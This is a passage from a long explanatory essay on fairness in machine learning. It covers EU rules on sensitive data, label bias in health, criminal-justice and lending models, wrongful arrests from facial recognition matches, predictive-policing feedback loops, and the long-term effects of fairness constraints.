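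Article 4a keeps the condition about synthetic data. The developer may use the real data only if doing so is strictly necessary, and must record why other data could not achieve the purpose. The developer must also limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The law thus treats synthetic data as the option to try first, although the Act does not define how effective the data must be. Synthetic data may be effective enough for some corrections, such as adding faces to a training set. Using it to detect bias is harder, because somebody has to check the synthetic records against real ones with the same group labels. Bhanot and colleagues found that fairness corrections worked differently on synthetic and real data, which gives a developer a good reason to argue that synthetic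 data is not enough.

The other conditions protect people but make checking harder. A developer that deletes the labels after correcting a model can't use them to see whether the bias returns a year later. If no other party may access the data, an outside researcher can't easily confirm the developer's result.

A separate rule affects labels from face classifiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics among the practices banned since February 2025. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer may still be able to sort training photographs this way. The EU is also considering a second package, which would change data protection law itself. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that member states agreed their position on the package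 on 21 October 2026, but it is still a proposal.

### Exposure and invisibility

The caution in these rules has historical grounds. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews, and the US government used census data to help round up Japanese Americans. A record of someone's sexual orientation or religion can become dangerous when a government changes or a database leaks, even if the developer who collected it meant well.

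Not recording which group people belong to protects them from that danger but lets errors go unnoticed. A hospital that records nobody's ethnicity cannot tell whether its model misses more disease in one ethnic group. If it does, the harm continues, and patients have no figures to support a complaint. Synthetic data reduce the number of organisations that hold sensitive records, since researchers can study records with ethnic labels that belong to no real person. Some organisation must still hold real records, because the generator has to learn from people whose ethnicity was recorded.

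A developer can also reduce exposure by asking fewer people. About 280 randomly chosen people per group are enough to estimate a share, such as an approval rate, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The developer could ask them for consent, keep their group labels away from the system that makes decisions, and use the labels only for testing. But those with most to fear may refuse, and they may also be the people the model treats worst.

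Individual consent can leave a group's interests unprotected. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers who were studying diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The university returned the samples and paid compensation in 2010. Synthetic records would not have prevented the harm, because a good generator preserves facts about the group. If 30% of a community has a disease, an accurate synthetic dataset shows the same rate while protecting each patient's identity. Even differential privacy does not stop outsiders from drawing conclusions about the community.

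Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and cultures. First Nations in Canada express it as ownership, control, access and possession. For synthetic data, this would let a community choose the categories, decide whether anyone may train a generator on its records, and approve each use of the output. The community could reject a label such as "Native American" that merges hundreds of nations, or refuse to let a company generate its members' faces. Whitney and Norman's suggestion that communities make their own synthetic data would fit this principle if the community also kept control of the generator.

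Community control also raises problems. Leaders may not speak for members who live elsewhere or disagree with them, and could block research into inequality within the community. Many groups that matter for fairness, such as women or people with dark skin, have no government to decide for them. European law also makes community control difficult, because Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data a developer holds, and a community organisation would presumably count as one. A community could instead collect the data itself with its members' explicit consent, which is a separate legal ground, and test a developer's model without handing over the records.

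## Outcome labels that record unequal treatment

A dataset can have the correct group label on every record and still contain wrong outcomes, as in the case of the engineer whose hiring model learned from assessors' ratings. Generating more records for a group reproduces this label bias because the new outcomes come from the same source.

### Two explanations for one table

Suppose a health service wants to predict who needs extra care. It has records of 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 200 people in each group need care. Doctors have identified 90% of those who need care in A but only 60% in B. The file therefore shows 180 cases in A and 120 in B, so the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. It lists the other 80 people in B who need care as not needing it.

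If a developer generates another 1,000 records for B, about 120 of them will be cases, so the rate will stay at 12%. The developer could instead match the rates by adding 73 synthetic cases, which makes 193 cases in 1,073 records, or 18%. But the generator can only learn what a case looks like from the 120 that doctors recorded. Suppose 600 members of B live near a clinic, 400 live far from one, and 20% of each group need care. Suppose also that doctors identified all 120 cases near the clinic and none of the 80 farther away. The synthetic records will then all describe people near a clinic too. A model trained on the new file will estimate a 29% risk for people near the clinic, whose true risk is 20%, and a risk of zero for everyone else. Gallon (2024) warns in *Synthetic Data and Health Equity* that synthetic health data may worsen inequity if developers ignore why the real data are missing.

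It is also possible that B has nothing to correct. The same file would result if only 133 members of B needed care and doctors identified 90% of them, as they did in A:

| Explanation | People in B who need care | Share identified | Recorded cases | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal recording | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| Unequal need | 133 | 90% | 120 | 13 |

The recorded rate is the rate of need multiplied by the share of cases that doctors identify. A recorded rate of about 12% could therefore mean that 20% of people need care and doctors identify 60% of them, or that 13.3% need care and doctors identify 90%. More records would make the recorded rate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Adding more variables about each patient would not help either, because the recorded rate for every kind of patient combines need and identification in the same way. If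 the second explanation is right, adding 73 cases to B will take care away from people in A who need it more.

Which explanation is correct is a factual question that someone can investigate. A developer could instead choose one by assuming that the groups are equal, or that the records are accurate, as in the worldviews that Friedler and colleagues describe. More generally, Kusner and Loftus point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020) that many causal models could have produced the same dataset, so choosing the right one usually takes experiments and expert knowledge in addition to the data.

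### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of label bias involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex health needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

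The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

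Costs matched while health did not because caring for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than caring for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare demands, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate the needs of Black patients.

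To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome that each one predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

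| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. That share was still far below the simulation's 46.5%, probably because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model can predict only imperfectly.

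The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Generating more records of Black patients would not have helped. The hospital already had almost 12,000 patient-years of data on them, and more records in the same pattern would have repeated the low cost of their care. A different technical change, replacing the label the model was trained to predict, removed most of the measured bias while keeping the same patients, features and training process. This was possible only because the hospital happened to have a second, better measure of need.

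The better measure may also be biased, because people who seldom see a doctor will have fewer diagnosed conditions. The 84% could therefore overstate the improvement. The new target directs help to more of the people who need it, but it doesn't remove the barriers that had kept spending on them low.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released a synthetic version. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to re-examine the algorithm in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*. They converted the algorithm's scores into predictions of the number of chronic conditions and found no detectable error overall, with an average of 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions in the sickest third of the records and too high elsewhere. That third included 49% of the Black patients' records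 and 33% of the White patients'. Within it, the underestimate was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients than for White patients.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or health. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.13 conditions for the health model, 0.47 smaller than for the cost model. These results describe the synthetic records and may not match the original patients exactly, but they show that synthetic data can help researchers find label bias when it includes a better outcome to compare with the biased one. This audit required the hospital to release health data as well as costs.

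### Arrests in place of offences

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train risk scores on whether the police arrested past defendants again. For drug crimes, there is good evidence that the gap between offending and arrest differs by race. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate.

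They asked how much this sort of error could change the conclusions about COMPAS. Out of every 1,000 White defendants, police rearrested about 390, and COMPAS failed to flag 187 of these. It wrongly flagged 140 of the other 610. Now suppose another 120 of the 610 reoffended without being caught, which would make the White reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black one. The true error rates would then depend on whether COMPAS had flagged those 120:

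| White defendants | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 23% | 48% |
| COMPAS flagged all 120 | 4% | 37% |
| COMPAS flagged none of the 120 | 29% | 60% |

In most of the possibilities between these extremes, the racial disparities would be larger than the recorded ones. The calculation makes simplifying assumptions, including that police arrested no innocent people and caught every Black defendant who reoffended. It is still a useful reply to the argument that the error-rate gaps in COMPAS merely reflect different rates of reoffending, because the gaps could be larger if the true rates were equal. The recorded data cannot rule out either extreme.

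Some developers use arrests for violent crime, which many researchers consider less biased. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at a higher rate for robbery and assault. Much of this difference arose because police made arrests less often in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may devote fewer resources to less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

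Label bias can therefore run in different directions for drug crimes and robbery, even for the same two groups. A developer who assumed that arrests always overstate Black offending and generated synthetic records to compensate could make a score for violent crime less accurate. The study covers only incidents that police knew about, so it can't show how many crimes went unreported.

Adding features to the data can make label bias worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) considers a score that uses a person's criminal record and neighbourhood. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other from a lightly policed one. The first is more likely to be arrested again, but three arrests in a lightly policed area probably reflect more offending, so the second may be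 more likely to commit another crime. In that case, including the neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out a feature if, once the other features are taken into account, it is related to the recorded outcome and the true one in opposite directions.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Sometimes the recorded outcome is accurate but exists only for people who received a favourable decision. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

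Suppose 1,000 members of group B apply for loans, the lender approves 400, and 300 of those repay. The true share of applicants who would repay could be anything from 30%, if all 600 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 90%, if all would have repaid. A generator trained on the 400 borrowers will produce records with a 75% repayment rate, which may be far too high for the 600 the lender refused. Recording those 600 as defaulters would treat each refusal as evidence that the applicant would not have repaid.

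The resulting bias can favour either group. If the lender held members of B to a higher standard, those it approved may repay more often than its borrowers in A, and B as a whole will look safer than it is. A model may also learn nothing useful about the kinds of people in B whom the lender always refused.

Adding records can help here if they bring in new information. A 2018 method by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova fills in missing outcomes for cases in which human experts consistently make the same decision, assuming that their agreement is a good guide to the outcome. If the experts share a prejudice, the method adds it to the data. A lender could get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would have to accept some losses.

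### When a correction can recover the truth

Under some assumptions, developers can correct label bias without seeing the true outcomes. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) assume that two groups, A and B, each have a best possible decision rule. Each rule selects the same share of its group and is wrong with the same probability, η, for everyone, so the groups have equal base rates. The training data are correct for A, but each positive outcome in B is recorded as negative with probability ν, regardless of the person's other features.

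The developer then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on this biased file, considering only rules that detect the same share of recorded positives in both groups. This constraint is called equal opportunity. If B makes up a share r of the population, the search finds the best possible rule whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

When B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, this holds for any ν below 1, so it works even if most of B's positive labels are wrong.

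The method works because the labelling errors are random. In the health example, random errors would make the 120 recorded cases in B a fair sample of all 200, so a rule that detects 80% of the 120 would also detect about 80% of the 200. Without the constraint, the biased labels might lead the training program to select almost nobody in B. The constraint discourages this because the program would also have to select almost nobody in A, where the labels are correct and the missed cases would increase its training error.

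Rebalancing can also recover the best rule in this setting. Blum and Stangl weight each recorded positive in B so that the group's rate of positives matches A's. For recorded rates of 18% and 12%, the weight is 1.61, equivalent to adding 73 cases to the 120. Rebalancing can therefore correct label bias if the groups really have equal needs and the missed cases resemble the recorded ones, which they did not in the example with the distant clinic.

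Reweighting stops working if the file is also missing records. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people in B need care, but half of them are labelled as not needing it, and two thirds of the 750 who don't need it are absent from the file. The file then contains 125 people recorded as needing care, 125 who are mislabelled and 250 who don't need it, so a quarter of B's records are cases. If A's records have the same rate, reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people in B who need care still have the wrong label, so a model appears to make as many errors by selecting all of them as by selecting none. Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal opportunity can still recover the best rule here if A is large enough and the outcomes are predictable enough.

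*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and decision rules. The extension requires that the most accurate rule be fair and, in a specific mathematical sense, robust, and that the amount of bias meet certain conditions. A developer can't verify these requirements from the biased data because they depend on the true outcomes.

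Whether a fairness constraint corrects biased labels depends on the kind of bias as much as the amount. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates a lender whose records understate repayment in one group by a uniform, linear amount. Requiring equal approval rates removed every disparity, while every other fairness constraint failed because it relied on the biased outcome. Blum and Stangl reach the opposite conclusion, that equal opportunity works and equal approval rates do not. The two results can both be right because they assume different errors. Equal approval rates also stopped working in the simulation when the error was no longer linear, a fragility the work itself points out.

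### Experiments with wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared label bias with a shortage of records by damaging the same training data in two ways. They removed members of a disadvantaged group, or changed some of the group's favourable or positive labels to negative, and tested the models on undamaged data. The table shows the gap in true-positive rates between groups:

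| Data and disadvantaged group | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

On the Adult data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as removing every woman. In six of Ceccon and colleagues' eight comparisons, leaving out the group produced a slightly smaller gap than including it with 20% of its positives mislabelled. Most of those differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that adding a mislabelled group does harm. The experiments are much stronger evidence that correct labels can matter more than equal numbers.

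COMPAS was an exception, probably because its other features reveal little about race. A model could predict a defendant's race from them with an AUC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for sex in Adult and nearly 1 in the X-rays. When a model can't infer which group someone belongs to, wrong labels in one group tend to lower its predictions for both.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses the same effect in models that score written applications. Suppose assessors give men 10 points more than equally good women. If a typical man's application implies an 80% chance that the applicant is male, and a typical woman's implies a 30% chance, the model reproduces 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points of the bias. The paper proposes describing each application by its scores on an explicit rubric instead of by a numerical summary of the whole text. This could help the engineer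 with the hiring model, even if the only outcome data he had were biased ratings. But a rubric could still carry information about sex, for example by rewarding unbroken employment.

Developers can also change the labels directly. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) list SMOTE as a remedy for too few records and a different method, which relabels some people close to the decision boundary, as the remedy for label bias. They built synthetic clinical datasets, each with one known kind of bias, and the matching remedies generally reduced the disparities. On a real task, predicting strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat, they did not know in advance which bias was present. The results there varied widely, and some combinations were counterproductive.

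### Testing against the same labels

Developers usually test a model on records they set aside from the original file, which have the same label bias as the training data. Consider one model that perfectly predicts who has a recorded need in the health example and another that perfectly predicts who truly needs care, assuming that 200 people in each group do:

| Model | Tested against | Cases missed (A / B) | False alarms (A / B) |
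|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the records | The records | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Predicts the records | True need | 10% / 40% | 0% / 0% |
| Predicts true need | The records | 0% / 0% | 2% / 9% |
| Predicts true need | True need | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The biased model gets a perfect fairness score on the recorded labels, even though it misses 40% of the people in B who need care. The correct model appears to raise more than three times as many false alarms in B as in A, because 80 of the people it rightly selects have the wrong label. A developer using this test would choose the biased model. A synthetic test set made from the same file would lead to the same mistake, however well it balanced the groups.

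*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a partial check that doesn't require the true outcome. It tests whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes, such as a student's grades, better than outcomes it should not predict, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference, but it gives the developer a reason to re-examine what the model is for.

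Passing is also limited evidence. The model that perfectly predicts the health service's records would still miss the 80 people, yet it would pass easily because it predicts recorded need without error and group membership much less well.

### Evidence from outside the file

Finding out which explanation of the health service's table is right requires measuring need without relying on the doctors' past decisions. The service could examine 400 randomly chosen members of B. It would expect to find about 80 who need care if recording is unequal and about 53 if need is lower in B. Even a million synthetic records could not settle the question, but these examinations could, because chance would typically move either figure by only 7 or 8.

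The right evidence depends on the outcome. Blood tests gave Obermeyer and colleagues a measure of illness that did not depend on spending, although hospital records contain results only for patients whose doctors ordered tests. Anonymous surveys can reveal drug use that never led to an arrest, but people may not answer honestly, and few would admit to a robbery. Victim surveys can count some violent crimes that nobody reported to the police.

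Audit studies like those of employers can also help. Kusner and Loftus suggest showing health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with a particular ethnic group. Different recommendations would support the view that the labels record unequal treatment. If the recommendations match, the labels could still be biased, partly because the experiment leaves out people who never reach a doctor.

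Synthetic data becomes more useful once a health service has outside evidence. If recording was unequal, the 400 examinations would find about 32 people whom doctors had missed. A generator could learn from them what missed cases look like, but it would have the same limits as any generator trained on so few people.

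## Balanced models in unequal institutions

Even if a developer repairs the data and the labels, and the resulting model has the same error rate in every group, the groups can still fare differently. An institution decides whom to run the model on, an official decides what to do with the result, and someone has to provide a loan or a treatment before anybody benefits.

### Equal error rates, unequal exposure

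Suppose a police force uses face recognition on two groups of equal size, and the software produces a false match in 0.1% of searches for either group. With 10,000 searches on group A and 40,000 on group B, the force gets 10 false matches in A and 40 in B. Software with half the error rate reduces these to 5 and 20, but members of B still face four times the risk.

The Federation of American Scientists report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that a group with more photographs in the database gets more false matches, because the database contains more lookalikes. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in 10 million pairs of different people within each of two groups, A and B, and never confuses the two groups. If the database has 200,000 photographs of A and 800,000 of B, a search for someone in A produces an average of 0.02 false matches, and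 a search for someone in B produces 0.08. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people in A produce 200 false matches, and 40,000 searches for people in B produce 3,200. Group B gets 16 times as many false matches, although the software is equally accurate for both groups.

London's Metropolitan Police, for example, scan passers-by with live cameras and compare them with a watchlist. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) cites research by Garbett, a Green Party politician who wants the scheme stopped. She found that more than half of the 2024 deployments took place in areas with an above-average share of Black residents, such as Thornton Heath, where the share is 40%.

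BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that police cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and produced only 10 false alerts. None led to an arrest, but eight of the 10 people misidentified were Black. The police called the imbalance statistically insignificant. That depends on the share of Black people among those scanned. If it was 40%, software equally accurate for all races would misidentify eight or more Black people in 10 false alerts only about 1% of the time. The cameras' location alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though a watchlist with many Black people on it might.

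### Arrests after a false match

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. Most of them are Black. Both authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of those arrested. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes another case in Jacksonville.

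Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran it through face recognition and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the match came from software, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. The detectives compared the photographs by eye but did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

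In at least seven cases, police put the matched person's photograph in a line-up. The software had picked that person from a huge database for looking like the suspect, and the people in the other photographs looked less like the suspect. A witness who then chooses the match adds little independent evidence. In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, the person who identified him had not seen the theft.

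Police also overlooked evidence that pointed elsewhere. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect on video was not pregnant. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota and lost her home. Her lawsuit alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

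A Washington Post investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, found that officers who arrested people on a facial recognition match without independent evidence were mostly breaking their own department's policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". New York's policy is to treat a match only as a lead, yet its police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the person the victim described.

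Human review is a weak safeguard because blurred or partly hidden faces are hard for people to identify, as they are for the software. People also recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races. FAS cites research in which combining human judgement with the software's output sometimes gave worse results than using the software alone.

### Whether better recognition protects people

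Baker (2022) argues in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* that the disparities between groups came largely from a few technical problems, and that recent improvements have reduced them. If so, better software should protect the groups that suffer most from false matches. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* also reports that the top-ranked algorithms showed very small differences between groups in the latest government tests.

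According to FAS, the ten best systems in tests published in March 2025 made, on average, about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one company said the difference between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice. The tests use good photographs, so they are weak evidence of how the systems perform on the surveillance images behind many wrongful arrests.

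Better software may also encourage more searches. If the error rate halves and the police triple their searches, the 10 and 40 false matches rise to 15 and 60. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that London's police plan to put cameras in the West End and Soho, after a six-month pilot in Croydon that scanned more than 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests.

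Even perfect recognition would not make exposure equal. Suppose 1% of each group is wanted for a minor offence. Searching 10,000 members of A and 40,000 of B would lead to 100 correct arrests in A and 400 in B. Whether that is unfair depends on why the police search B more often. B's neighbourhoods may have more victims of serious crime and residents who want more policing, or the police may always have concentrated on those neighbourhoods.

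Detroit reduced exposure to facial recognition by changing its rules. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* describes the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence before they hold such a line-up. The local news outlet BridgeDetroit reports that the department ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, down 91% from 2023, and that the department credits the new policy. A 2019 policy had already banned arrests based on a match alone, but it did not prevent Woodruff's arrest.

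All nine searches in 2025 were for Black males, so the settlement reduced the number of searches without changing whom they targeted. The department has no figures on arrests or convictions that resulted from the technology, so nobody can say how many crimes go unsolved because of the reduction in searches.

Courts may impose similar limits elsewhere. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge let the lawsuit continue but has not decided whether the detective did what the plaintiff alleges.

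### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police find more crime where they look for it. A model that directs patrols therefore shapes the records it later learns from, as a generator does in model collapse. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this for drug crime in Oakland, California, partly with synthetic data:

1. They took a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used drugs.
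2. They compared these estimates with the drug arrests that police recorded in 2010.
3. They fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. It predicts each day's crime from recent crimes in each square.
4. They counted how often the algorithm would have sent extra patrols to each square in 2011.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in those places. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, adds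 in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that this would happen even if the first records were representative.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with a model of one officer and two areas:

1. Put red balls for area A and black balls for area B in an urn, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that area, and put the ball back.
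3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

If the areas have equal crime rates, the officer never learns this, and the long-run division of patrols depends on the starting records and on chance. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, a fair division would send about 52% of patrols to B, but B's share eventually approaches 100%. Even at 52%, B supplies about 55% of new records, because it has slightly more crime and receives slightly more patrols. Those records increase its patrols, which produce still more records.

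This can take a very long time. With rates of 10% and 11%, the ratio of A's records to B's halves only when B's records have multiplied about 2,000 times. Larger differences take effect faster. In a simulation based on Lum and Isaac's data, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. Within 1,000 days, all patrols went to the first area, although it had only 57% of the two areas' estimated drug use.

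Counting crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula implies that the first area would receive about 60% of patrols. That is close to the correct 57%, but the result depends on reports from both areas matching the true crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback by discarding some records of the crimes that patrols discover. The chance of keeping a record from one area equals the share of patrols that went to the other. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, but A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100. If 10% of patrols find a crime, they record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves nine from each. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to its area's patrols would have the same effect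 without discarding anything.

In simulations, the correction kept PredPol's forecasts close to the true division of crime, though they varied a lot from day to day. The correction works because the police know where they sent their officers. A generator fitted only to the crime records lacks that information and would reproduce the 90 to 10 split. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate in both areas, so it may fail if they search people more aggressively in one of them. It does not address whether the police should pursue drug possession at all.

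These studies simulate policing. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac did not use forecasts from an actual deployment. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a field experiment in Los Angeles. Two of the three researchers are founders of PredPol. They randomly assigned days to patrol maps drawn by the algorithm or by human analysts, and found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests. This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either method was fair, because both could have sent officers to the same over-policed areas.

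### Loans that raise or lower credit scores

A lender's decisions also affect the people it will assess later. Borrowers who repay usually improve their credit scores, while those who default damage them. In the model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), and a loan changes the score by an average of

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

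Here c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. The change in a group's average score is then

Δμ = Σₓ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default removes 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The lender needs a higher chance, say 80%, because it loses more on a default than it earns in interest. Now divide group B into five equal bands with repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The lender approves the safest bands first:

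| Share of B approved | Average change for the last band added | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +35 | +7 |
| 40% | +5 | +8 |
| 60% | −40 | 0 |
| 80% | −70 | −14 |

A lender that only seeks profit approves 20% of B. A rule that requires equal approval rates raises B's scores if the common rate is 40%, leaves them unchanged at 60% and lowers them at 80%. The lender chooses the common rate that reduces its profit least, so if B is small, the rate will be close to the one it would choose for A alone. In the earlier example, adding 400 synthetic repayers had a similar effect, because it increased approvals without changing anybody's real chance of repaying.

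Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay is sometimes safer. But Liu and colleagues found that no single rule is always best, and that this requirement can lead the lender to approve fewer members of B than it would without any rule.

The result also depends on whether the records are accurate. If the lender believes that the third band has a 40% chance of repaying when the true chance is 70%, approving 60% of B raises the average score by 9 points instead of leaving it unchanged. Label bias against a group therefore strengthens the case for equal approval rates.

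A lender can also aim directly to raise borrowers' later scores. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit, which here would mean approving 40% if the lender accepted the cost. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of choosing a model with an unfair long-term effect below a limit set by the user. Such methods need good information about how loans affect borrowers. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the mix of applicants changes with the economy, so a lender has to keep checking.

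Liu and colleagues assume that the score captures everything relevant to repayment, but it may miss wealth, which protects borrowers when something goes wrong. Suppose 30% of the second band lose their jobs and default because they have no savings. If savings carried half of them through, 85% of the band would repay, and the average gain from a loan would rise from 5 points to 27.5. This matters for racial inequality because, in the US Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median white family had about $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $45,000. Synthetic records of successful borrowers do not give real borrowers savings, but a lender could offer payment holidays, or a government could provide emergency grants.

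### Officials who treat equal scores differently

Officials can reintroduce a disparity that a model has avoided. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants with score-based recommendations for release. If judges reject the recommendation for 20% of one group and 30% of the other, 100 more people remain in jail in the second group than in the first.

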